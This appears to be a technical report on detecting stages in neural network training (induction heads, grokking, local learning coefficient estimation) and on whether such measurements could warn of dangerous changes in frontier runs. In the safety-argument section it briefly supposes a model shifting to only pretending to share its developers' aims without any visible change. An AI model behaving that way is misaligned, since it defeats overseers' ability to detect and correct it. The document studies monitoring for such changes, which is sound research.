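# Detecting stages in the training of small models, and whether this could warn of abrupt changes in frontier training

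## Sudden changes in training and the case for watching for them

Some of a neural network's abilities, and some of the internal mechanisms behind them, form within a short part of a long training run. Stage detection is the attempt to locate these periods by measuring the network repeatedly as it trains. Researchers have done most of this work on small networks trained on artificial problems. A separate and harder question is whether the same measurements could be used to warn developers of a very large model that a dangerous ability, or a change in the model's goals, is about to emerge.

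A neural network computes outputs from inputs using many adjustable numbers called parameters. A small research model may have a few hundred thousand parameters, and a commercial language model may have billions or more. Training starts with random parameter values and adjusts them in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. A language model predicts text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Pretraining, the first and usually longest part of a language model's training, consists only of learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

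Researchers measure progress through a training run in steps or in tokens processed. They periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's parameters at that point, and most of what is known about how networks change during training comes from studying these checkpoints. They also choose a random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of the run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed lets researchers see how much of an outcome was due to chance. This is easy with small models, but a frontier run, the training of one of the largest and most capable models of its time, normally happens only once.

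Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Within a layer, only the attention heads move information between positions in the text, while the rest of the layer works on each position separately. A head scores each earlier position by comparing a "query" made from the current position with a "key" made from the earlier one, then copies information mostly from the positions that score highest. In a trained model, many heads have recognisable functions.

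A transition is a change in behaviour or internal structure that is fast compared with the rest of training. A stage is the period between two detected boundaries, during which one kind of change dominates. Much of the literature uses the terms "phase transition" or "phase change", but this report uses "transition" to avoid implying that the change resembles a physical one such as melting.

### Induction heads

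The standard example of a transition in language models involves a circuit that copies. Given the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, most people would guess that C comes next. A model that has learned only which tokens are common, or which usually follow B, has no particular basis for predicting C.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, traced the ability to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, writes into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position that holds C also records that B preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head attends from the final B to the position with that record, which holds C, and raises C's probability. An ordinary transformer with one layer cannot do this, because a head scores an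 earlier position only by what that position already contains, and the position of C contains nothing about B until the first head has written it there.

The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could test for it on repeated random sequences, where knowledge of ordinary language is no help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that came next the last time the current token appeared, and if its output made that token more likely. They followed 34 transformers through training and compared when these heads appeared with how much each model gained from context, measured as its loss on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th. The gain was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. (With a gain of 0.4 nats, the probability the model gives the correct token is, on a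 geometric average, about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

This change appeared in the overall loss curve as a small bump, where the loss briefly fell more steeply than it had just before. Everywhere else in training, the curve steadily flattened. Monitoring the loss could miss narrower changes, because this one was unusually broad and the loss averages over a great many tokens. Olsson and colleagues point out that a skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it. Some predictions also get worse at a transition. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After the change, the models did worse on that first "Potter" because they now predicted that the earlier pattern would repeat.

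Two things happening together need not mean that one causes the other, and here the study has something better than coincidence to offer. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head's key at position *j* became a blend of the keys for the current and the previous token:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a trainable number and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. This "smeared key" builds the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, so the circuit no longer needs two layers. One-layer models with this change showed the in-context gain they otherwise lacked, and the transition came earlier in two-layer models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of the gain. The evidence is weaker for large models, because the team did not run such removals at full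 scale. The transition in those models may be a broader change, such as the model learning to combine layers at all, with induction heads as one of several results.

A more practical limit is how often checkpoints were saved. The small models had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, but for the larger ones, which went up to 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15, mostly at doubling intervals. One of these falls at 2.15 billion tokens and the next, where the number of tokens per step stayed constant, at about 4.3 billion, so only one checkpoint is inside the window. Checkpoints this far apart can show that a change occurred between two of them, but hardly how abrupt it was. A monitor that used only these checkpoints could not have raised an alarm about a change until the next checkpoint was saved.

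### Why researchers use synthetic tasks

Induction heads also form in models that are not trained on language. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports this in transformers that must label a new example after seeing labelled examples in their context. The loss dropped suddenly to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99%, coinciding with the formation of the induction circuit. The models then handled examples and label pairs absent from training, so they had not simply memorised the sequences.

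An experiment of this kind has several advantages over pretraining on web text. The experimenter knows the right answer to every question, and often the best possible method for reaching it, and can compare the network with both. Runs take little compute, so the experimenter can repeat them with new seeds or with one ingredient changed. Because a program generates all the data, the experimenter also controls exactly which regularities it contains, and can even leave out the one that an ability depends on to check that a warning method raises no alarm. Two such tasks recur throughout the literature on stages.

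Grokking is a delayed jump in performance on unseen data, long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the tables of mathematical operations. In their best-known example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near 1,000,000. The models had about 400,000 parameters, and such experiments fit on a single graphics processor. The length of the delay varies greatly with the set-up. For the division example, the team switched off weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero that helps generalisation, to show how late the jump can come. On another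 table, close to the smallest amount of data that sufficed, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. On some operations the networks never generalised within the time allowed, so any alarm predicting a jump in those runs would have been false.

Grokking interests people who study warnings because outward measurements of training show so little for so long. Its relevance to language models is uncertain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of research on neural network internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that grokking has been seen almost exclusively in closed problems of this type. They add that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale pretraining, which differs in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

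In-context linear regression is closer to what a language model does. Each prompt is based on a linear function, which multiplies the entries of an input vector *x* by fixed weights *w* and adds up the results. The transformer is given pairs of inputs and outputs, (*x*₁, *w*·*x*₁), (*x*₂, *w*·*x*₂) and so on, then a new input whose output it must predict. Every prompt has fresh weights, so the network cannot store the answer in its parameters and has to work it out from the examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) trained a model of 9.5 million parameters from scratch on this task, with 20-dimensional inputs. The best possible method for this problem is known to be least squares, the textbook way of fitting a line to data, which needs 20 examples to recover the function exactly. The transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples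 and 0.0006 with 40. Memorisation cannot explain this, because training included about 32 million weight vectors, and even the best match among them would have left an error of about 0.2. The study concerns what a finished model can do, but the task suits the study of training just as well, since researchers can measure how far the predictions are from least squares at any checkpoint.

### The safety argument

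The research agenda *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) makes the fullest early case for treating transitions as a safety matter. It starts from a principle of software verification: checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough to establish that a system does what its makers think it does, so some understanding of its internal computation is necessary. The agenda proposes building this understanding one transition at a time, much as embryologists explain a body by the key steps of its development. Its main tools come from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning centered on the geometry of the loss. They include the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how far parameters can change without changing the loss.

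In what Hoogland and colleagues call its mundane form, the agenda would establish when structure changes during training, which parameters the change involves, and how it fits with what the network already contains. Evaluators would then know when and where to look, and safety work would need fewer resources. In the ideal form, developers would prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities such as deceptiveness from forming, or "abort training when we detect these transitions". Hoogland and colleagues also listed ways the agenda could fail. For example, too little of what matters might form in transitions, or transitions might be too frequent to sort through.

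In a comment on the post, the user johnswentworth argued that it undersold its own case. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so an outside observer can see where its behaviour is heading and has time to react. At a transition, "changes are sudden, extrapolation fails rapidly", so the commenter considered transitions the most important points for a safety effort to detect. The commenter called this argument hand-wavy, but three years later Barez and colleagues argued similarly that if a little more training can bring a new capability, tests on an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the final model.

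Measuring behaviour alone could also miss some changes. Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that two models can reach the same loss through different internal mechanisms, and that models which behave identically on the training data can behave differently in use. In the extreme case, a model might shift from sharing its developers' aims to only pretending to share them, with no change in its loss or test scores.

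These arguments explain why a warning would be valuable, but they do not show that one is available. If extrapolating from behaviour fails at a transition, as in johnswentworth's version of the argument, a warning has to come from something else, presumably an internal quantity that is already changing while behaviour stays the same. In grokking, the standard example, researchers found that the circuit responsible grows gradually during the long delay before the model generalises, but they found this by going back over runs whose outcome they already knew.

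### Finding, noticing and forecasting

"Detecting a transition" can mean any of three tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

Retrospective detection takes place after the training run is over. The analyst has all the checkpoints, including those from after the change, and often knows what the network ended up able to do. The aim is to establish when the change took place and what it consisted of. The induction-head study worked this way, as did the first phase of the 2023 agenda. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* proposed taking trained networks already known to contain a certain structure, searching their training for transitions, and comparing the transitions with the structure. This is a reasonable place to start for science. It also allows methods that nobody could use while watching a run, such as smoothing a curve with later measurements or choosing a threshold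 after seeing where the jump came.

In live detection, the monitor at step *t* can use only the measurements up to *t*, and its rule must be fixed beforehand. It succeeds if it raises an alarm during the change or soon after, early enough for someone to pause the run and test the model.

A forecast has to come before the event and give some idea of when it will occur. False alarms also have to be rare, since a forecaster that raised an alarm in every run could catch every event. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) turns these requirements into a scoring rule. It defines an event as the first time a measured ability crosses an absolute threshold. The forecaster reads the run's log as it grows and may raise one alarm. Its lead time is how long before the event it raised the alarm, with no credit for late alarms, and its false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the event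 in which it raised one. A rule that only reacts to each transition as it starts is "a nowcast, not a forecast", but it can still rank runs perfectly from earliest transition to latest, so Howe insists on reporting lead time alongside accuracy.

People easily confuse identifying a change in hindsight with predicting it. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, tells students on a course page that researchers could predict exactly when grokking would occur, before the validation scores showed it, by tracking two competing circuits across checkpoints. The circuits did change first. But Barez and colleagues explain that measures of this type are usually derived from the finished network and then applied to earlier checkpoints. To count as a forecast, the same measure would have to predict when grokking will occur in a new run, using a threshold set in advance.

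The agenda's proponents were more careful. In a comment on the 2023 post, Mikhail Samin asked whether one could look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the post, replied that training and test performance are lagging indicators, and that in the group's limited experience the theory's measures showed a transition under way sooner. He did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. Murfet hoped for better live detection and left open whether transitions could be forecast.

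Whether an alarm is early also depends on which event it is supposed to warn of. An alarm that goes off as a previous-token head forms detects that head as it happens, but it also forecasts the induction head if one reliably follows. Anyone who claims an early warning therefore has to name the event, or the claim can't be scored.

The two halves of the 2023 ideal also have different requirements. Live detection would be enough to abort a run once a dangerous ability has begun to appear, provided that someone acts on the alarm. Preventing the ability from forming requires a forecast early enough to change the data or the training method. Retrospective detection can do neither for the run it describes, though it may show what to watch for in the next one. A method for finding stages has to meet these standards before it counts as a warning system. Barez and colleagues judged in November 2026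 that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals was still retrospective.

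## Estimating the learning coefficient of a checkpoint

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) from one checkpoint and a sample of data, without knowing beforehand what structure to look for. Tracking an induction head through training, by contrast, requires knowing what an induction head is and how to test for one. If the LLC changes quickly from one checkpoint to the next, something in the network's internal organisation has probably changed too, but the LLC alone is not enough to identify what.

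The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which is based on the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted the coefficient to individual trained networks and developed a practical way to estimate it.

### Volume near a minimum

Let *w*\* be a local minimum of the loss *L*, meaning a parameter setting that no small change can improve. Pick a small tolerance ε and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of *L*(*w*\*). These settings fill a certain volume *V*(ε) of parameter space, which shrinks as the tolerance does. The LLC, written λ, is the exponent that governs the shrinking:

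$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

Here *c* is a constant. In some cases a power of log(1/ε) also multiplies the right-hand side, but λ is still the exponent of ε. Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2 to the power λ, so specifying the parameters takes λ more bits.

The simplest cases have one parameter, with the minimum at zero. If the loss is *w*², the settings within tolerance ε range from −√ε to √ε. The length of this range is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. If the parameter has no effect on the loss, the length never shrinks and λ is 0. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the range for *w*² from 0.2 to 0.02, but the range for *w*⁴ only from about 0.63 to 0.2.

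When the loss is a sum of separate terms like these, their contributions to the LLC add up. A loss that is quadratic in all *d* of its parameters therefore has an LLC of *d*/2, the largest possible value. The loss *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has an LLC of 1, and so does *w*₁² + *w*₂² when a third parameter doesn't affect the loss. Contributions don't add up this way when terms are multiplied. The loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the region of low loss is large and the LLC is only 1/4. Products are common in neural networks because each layer multiplies the output of the one before.

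The more familiar way to describe the shape of a minimum is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, but it measures curvature, which is different from degeneracy. Changing the loss from *w*² to 100*w*² raises the second derivative from 2 to 200, but the LLC stays at 1/2. A parameter with loss *w*⁴ and an unused parameter both have a second derivative of zero at the minimum, although their LLCs are 1/4 and 0, so the Hessian can't distinguish a parameter that affects the loss weakly from one that doesn't affect it at all.

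The two measures are also clearly not interchangeable in practice. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, computed both while a small transformer learned in-context linear regression. For part of the run, the LLC kept rising after the curvature had begun to fall, and the Hessian statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. The team had used the LLC to define those boundaries, so this doesn't prove that the LLC is the better guide.

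A lower LLC means a simpler model only in a restricted sense. The LLC measures how precisely the parameters of a particular architecture must be set to implement a solution. Lau and colleagues give the example of a one-parameter model that puts weight *w*⁸ on the identity function and 1 − *w*⁸ on a random lookup table. The identity function is simpler by any ordinary standard, yet its LLC is 1/2 and the lookup table's is 1/16, because the loss hardly changes near *w* = 0, where the model is the lookup table. The same parameters can also have a different LLC on a different dataset.

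### Why a Bayesian learner switches solutions

The LLC's link to abrupt change comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one parameter setting. It spreads probability over all of them and, after seeing *n* examples, gives more to the settings that predicted those examples well. The probability of ending up in a given region of parameter space is proportional to exp(−*F*ₙ), where *F*ₙ is the region's free energy. Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions, the free energy of a region around a minimum *w*\* is

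$$F_n = n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n + \text{smaller terms}$$

where *L*ₙ is the average loss on the *n* examples and the logarithm is natural. The first term rewards accuracy. The second follows from the volume rule: after *n* examples, only settings whose loss is within roughly 1/*n* of the minimum still carry much probability, and they fill a volume proportional to *n* to the power −λ. The accuracy term grows in proportion to *n* while the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so accuracy matters more and more as data accumulate.

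Suppose a network has two available solutions, one with a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 5, the other with a loss of 0.09 and an LLC of 50. If we keep only the first two terms, their free energies after 10,000 examples are about 1,046 and 1,361, and the learner puts almost all its probability on the simpler solution. The free energies are equal when 0.01*n* = 45 log *n*, near *n* = 48,600. At 60,000 examples they are about 6,055 and 5,950, and nearly all the probability has moved to the more accurate solution. Near the crossing, each new example changes the difference by about 0.009, so the odds switch quickly, from 100 to 1 for the simpler solution to 100 to 1 against it in about 1,000 examples, or 2% of the data seen by then. The smaller terms would shift the crossing point somewhat, with an extra 10 units of free energy on one side moving it by about 1,100 examples.

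Gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference in that it keeps a single parameter setting and moves it downhill in small steps, so it cannot jump to a distant region merely because that region has a lower free energy. The *n* in the formula counts examples, not training steps. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometric account also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. There is some evidence that the two processes behave similarly. In small autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their inputs, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found rapid switches between ways of encoding the data under both gradient descent and Bayesian learning, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly with them. This is a reason to measure the LLC during ordinary training, though it does not provide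 a formula for the step at which a transition will occur.

### From the formula to an estimate

Rearranging the free energy formula gives λ ≈ (*F*ₙ − *nL*ₙ(*w*\*)) / log *n*. But nobody can compute *F*ₙ directly for a real network, because it is defined by an integral over a region with as many dimensions as the network has parameters.

Lau and colleagues begin by replacing the hard edge of the region with a soft pull back towards the checkpoint. This gives a probability distribution over parameter settings, the localised posterior:

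$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

The number β is an inverse temperature, and raising it concentrates the distribution on settings with a low loss. The localisation strength γ determines how closely the distribution stays around *w*\*. Next they use a result that Watanabe published in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012): if β is set to 1/log *n*, the average of *nL*ₙ(*w*) over the posterior matches the free energy in its leading terms. An average is much easier to estimate than an integral. Substituting it for *F*ₙ gives the estimator:

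$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right]$$

In words, one perturbs the parameters as the distribution prescribes, measures how far the loss rises on average, and multiplies by *n*β.

The one-parameter cases show why this is the right multiplier. Without the pull, a loss that rises as *w*² gives a bell-curve distribution and an average rise in loss of 1/(2*n*β), which becomes 1/2 after multiplication. For *w*⁴ the average rise is 1/(4*n*β), which becomes 1/4, and for an unused parameter it is zero. The shrinking volumes gave the same values. The pull makes the match less exact. If the loss rises as *aw*², the contribution is 1/2 multiplied by 2*n*β*a*/(2*n*β*a* + γ), so a shallow direction counts for too little when γ is large compared with 2*n*β*a*. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the localised estimate converges to the true LLC under suitable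 conditions on γ.

What remains is to draw samples from the distribution. The standard tool is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. It starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\epsilon n\beta}{2}\,\nabla L_m(w) + \frac{\epsilon\gamma}{2}\,(w^*-w) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi$$

where *L*ₘ is the average loss on a random batch of *m* examples and ξ is a list of independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, one for each parameter. In this formula ε is the step size, not the tolerance of the volume definition. The first term moves the parameters downhill, the second draws them back towards the checkpoint, and the last adds random noise of variance ε to every parameter. One step costs about as much as one step of ordinary training. The resulting sequence of settings is called a chain.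 The analyst usually runs several independent chains, discards the early part of each, averages the batch losses that the chains have computed anyway, subtracts the checkpoint's own loss and multiplies by *n*β.

Older samplers correct their numerical errors at every step using the whole dataset. SGLD skips this correction to save computation, so its samples are not guaranteed to follow the intended distribution. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether the chains have converged without a known true value, and that tuning them is resource-intensive. The paper's alternative is an exact method for functions of two parameters.

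Theory gives the true LLC for one family of large networks, deep linear networks. These are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearities in between, so they can only compute linear functions, but their loss is highly degenerate because many combinations of matrices have the same product. Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks, with up to about 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates closely matched the theoretical values at all sizes. The estimates were also accurate when measured at a point found by training instead of a known perfect solution. This is good evidence that the sampler works in high dimensions, but it covers only linear networks at or near a minimum, on data generated by a network of the same form. *From Global to Local* (2025) has since made networks with a computable LLC into a benchmark for comparing samplers.

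For ordinary networks, no true value is available to check estimates against, and Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates only between models that share a context. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, by changing one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each led to a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on unseen images. Training loss had reached zero in most of these runs, so the models could not be distinguished by training loss alone.

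### Choosing the settings

The step size matters most. If it is too small, the chain does not spread far enough in the steps allowed, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make it overflow. Lau and colleagues recommend a check borrowed from older samplers, which is to compute, for perhaps one step in twenty, the probability that an exact sampler would have accepted the step. They recommend an average between 0.90 and 0.95, and reducing the step size if the average is lower. (Their appendix states this adjustment backwards.) Bigger networks tend to need smaller steps and so longer chains. For the deep linear networks, the step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 100 million, while the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Some later work adapts the step size to each parameter, as *Patterning in Practice*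 (2026) did for a model of 9 billion parameters.

The theoretical value of β, which sets the temperature, is 1/log *n*. With a million examples, this makes *n*β about 72,000, and the gradient term becomes so strong that the chain is stable only with a tiny step size, at which the noise hardly moves the parameters. Hoogland and colleagues instead set *n*β to *m*/log *m*, where *m* is the batch size, which gives 21.7 for batches of 100. As a rule of thumb, they keep β as large as stability allows, up to the theoretical value. A lower β makes sampling easier, but the chain then samples parameters with a much higher loss, further from the small loss tolerances in the definition of the learning coefficient.

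The localisation strength should be as small as possible while still keeping the chains from moving to a better solution. Lau and colleagues suggest values between 1 and 10 for difficult cases and warn that a very high value outweighs the loss, so that the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. Work on transformers has nonetheless used values in the hundreds.

A chain is long enough when its loss has stopped rising. If the loss is still drifting upward, even slowly, the estimate can be considerably too low. Lau and colleagues kept only the last 10% of each chain in their main experiments. Running more chains reduces random error but does not correct the underestimate if every chain is too short.

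Batch size appears to matter less. Hoogland and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect over the sizes they tried with the regression transformer, and for their language model they used the largest batch that fit in memory. Under their rule, changing the batch size also changes the temperature.

They also reset the random seed before measuring each checkpoint, so that every checkpoint is measured with the same noise and batches. This smooths the curve without changing its overall shape, which helps when comparing neighbouring checkpoints. It can also make the estimates look more certain than they are, because an error from one unlucky sequence of noise may repeat at every checkpoint. For the regression transformer, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 4.2 units over training, so a change of two or three units in its estimate could easily be noise.

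The settings vary widely between studies. Two of the examples below come from *Patterning* (2026), whose experiments included a language model and a transformer that checks whether parentheses balance.

| Network | *n*β | γ | Step size | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 100 million parameters (Lau and colleagues) | about 72,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 steps, last 10% kept |
| Language model, 3 million parameters (Hoogland and colleagues) | 21.7 | 100 | 10⁻³ | 20 chains of 200 steps |
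| Language model (*Patterning*) | 30 | 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 chains of 300 draws |
| Parenthesis checker (*Patterning*) | 100 | 500 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 chains of 5,000 draws |

An LLC of 50 from one row is therefore not comparable with an LLC of 50 from another. Within a single training run, the settings have to stay fixed throughout, or the curve may move because the measurement changed. Hoogland and colleagues chose their regression settings with a sweep over final checkpoints, then tried them on some earlier ones, because settings that behave well at the end of training can diverge near the beginning. Someone monitoring a run in progress has no final checkpoint, so the settings would have to come from an earlier, similar run. If those settings failed halfway through, that person would have to remeasure all the saved checkpoints.

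### What failure looks like

The basic diagnostic is the LLC trace, a plot of the running estimate against the number of sampling steps. In a healthy trace, the estimate rises as the chain moves away from the checkpoint and then levels off. Separate chains reach broadly similar values, though a fair amount of scatter is normal.

A diverging chain is easy to spot because its trace rises sharply, often until the numbers overflow. This happens when the step size is too large for the steepness of the loss, and reducing the step size or *n*β usually helps.

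A chain that has not converged is easier to miss. Its trace is smooth and the values look reasonable, but the trace is still rising when sampling stops, so the estimate depends on when the analyst stopped. Running the chain for longer fixes this, as does using a larger step size if the chain remains stable. Comparing two checkpoints using unconverged chains is risky because the difference between their estimates may reflect how quickly each chain spreads rather than where it would have settled.

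The third failure is escape to a better optimum. The chain leaves the neighbourhood for a region with a lower loss, and the trace turns downwards, sometimes suddenly. If the chain spends long enough below the checkpoint's loss, the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), on networks trained to satisfy physical equations, explains that a negative estimate means the checkpoint was not a minimum. Lau and colleagues point out that it can also happen at a true minimum if the chain moves far enough away. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, chains that started from solutions with a higher loss sometimes dropped into a better one, and smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains. A stronger pull towards the checkpoint also helps.

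An escape can mislead a monitor when the estimate stays positive. Averaging a few low-loss samples with the rest lowers the estimated LLC, which looks the same on a curve of LLC against training time as the model becoming simpler. Someone should therefore check the traces before a falling LLC triggers an alarm. In the ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverging estimates by hand, which was harmless because they were rare. If the failures cluster at a transition, removing them would discard the most important checkpoints.

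### How far the samples stray in a real case

The language model in the table shows how local such a measurement is. Hoogland and colleagues trained this two-layer model, which had about 3 million parameters, for 50,000 steps on a broad collection of text. Measuring all its checkpoints took around 200 hours on one graphics processor. They plot the absolute LLC and tabulate its changes over five successive parts of training, which were +26.4, +22.5, −1.57, +8.62 and +1.77, or 57.7 in total. If the estimate was near zero at the start, the final LLC is about 58, far below the 1.5 million that *d*/2 would give.

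Dividing 57.7 by the *n*β of 21.7 gives the average rise in loss that lies behind the estimate, about 2.7 nats. This means that the sampled copies of the model gave the correct next token, on a geometric average, about one fourteenth of the probability that the original gave it. Over the whole of training the loss had fallen by 4.5 nats, so the perturbations undid some 60% of the improvement. At step 900 the loss was only about 2.1 nats above its final value, so the typical sample predicted text worse than the model had after 2% of its training. (The calculation depends on the starting value. Every 10 units by which the initial estimate differed from zero would change the result by about 0.5 nats.)

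At the theoretical temperature for a million examples, the same LLC would correspond to an average rise of only 0.0008 nats. The LLC is defined in the limit where the tolerance goes to zero, and a rise of 2.7 nats is far from that limit. The estimate therefore describes the broad surroundings of the checkpoint, smoothed over a scale that the analyst chose. It can still be informative, but it cannot be interpreted as the exponent in the volume formula, and it may not reflect changes finer than that scale.

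### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory assumes that *w*\* is a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training almost never is one, since the loss is still going down. On a slope, about half of the nearby settings have a lower loss than the checkpoint, so the volume within tolerance does not shrink towards zero as the tolerance does, and the definition yields no useful exponent.

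The estimator's formula still gives a number when the checkpoint is far from a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues call it surprising that the procedure works there, because one would expect the chains to keep moving towards lower loss. In their experiments, the estimates were stable throughout training as long as the localisation was strong enough.

A short calculation suggests why. If the loss near the checkpoint is treated as a plain slope with a gradient of size *g*, the chain settles downhill where the pull balances the slope, and this contributes −(*n*β)²*g*²/γ to the estimate. With the language model's settings, the contribution is −4.7*g*², which is modest unless the gradient is large. With *n*β at 72,000 and γ at 1, it would be about −5 billion times *g*², and the estimate would be meaningless anywhere except at a minimum. The high temperature and strong pull therefore make the measurement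 usable in mid-training, although they also take it further from the definition. The strong pull also makes the estimate miss detail. By the earlier formula, a direction in which the language model's loss rises as *aw*² contributes at least 1/4, half its proper value of 1/2, only if *a* is at least 2.3. Stable estimates therefore show that the slope isn't swamping the measurement, but not that the measurement is accurate.

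Hoogland and colleagues suggest that when a checkpoint is not at a critical point of the training loss, the estimate may be the LLC of a different loss function for which it is, but they leave the question open. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) develops a version of this idea for models of sequences. It breaks the data distribution into components called modes and considers a loss that keeps only the coarser ones, called an effective potential. When sampling at a low β cannot distinguish this loss from the full one, the estimate reflects only the coarse modes, and raising β makes it reflect finer ones too. On this account, a half-trained network could be near a minimum for the patterns it has already learned while still on a slope for the rest. The LLC curve would then reflect what the network has learned so far, but it still has to be shown that real checkpoints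 are near such minima.

Other papers make weaker claims. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that the estimate can sensibly be read as an approximation to the true LLC near a local minimum. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) calls its measurement a "finite SGLD response" and notes that changing the temperature or the sampling radius changes the distribution being sampled. That name also suits measurements at mid-training checkpoints, where the procedure measures how much the loss responds to a specified amount of noise. To establish whether changes in this response mark real stages of learning, researchers need to compare them with what the network can do.

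## Dividing a small training run into stages

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers, used the curves to divide each run into stages, and then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that coincided with those stages. One transformer was the language model of about 3 million parameters described above. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression.

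### From a curve to a set of boundaries

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save checkpoints throughout the run.
2. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, with the same sampling settings every time.
3. Fit a lightly smoothed curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that doesn't assume a formula for the curve's shape.
4. Compute the slope of the fitted curve with respect to the logarithm of the step number.
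5. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or wherever its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

The idea comes from the Bayesian picture, in which a learner stays near one solution, with a steady LLC, and then switches to another. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger networks to change more gradually, with brief pauses between changes. They therefore place boundaries at pauses in the LLC and count the period of change between two pauses as a stage. This reverses the more obvious division, which would treat jumps as the boundaries between steady stages.

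Software can run the procedure without further human judgement once someone has fixed its settings, but four choices can move, create or remove a boundary.

Checkpoint spacing limits how short a stage the procedure can find. The team saved the language model every 10 steps and mostly analysed every tenth checkpoint. For the regression transformer, they kept 190 checkpoints. They spaced 100 of these evenly, about 5,000 steps apart, and the rest logarithmically to cover the start of training. Evenly spaced checkpoints alone would have missed the first stage, which lasted 1,000 steps.

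Every wiggle in a noisy curve has a point of zero slope, so too little smoothing creates false stage boundaries. Too much smoothing can erase a short stage or merge it with its neighbours.

Hoogland and colleagues use logarithmic time because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly later in training. The slope against log *t* is the ordinary slope multiplied by *t*, so an LLC rising by one unit per 1,000 steps has a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 50 at step 50,000. Peaks and troughs occur at the same step on either axis because the slope there is zero. But a pause in the middle of a rise, where the slope is small but not zero, can move to a different step or stop counting as a pause.

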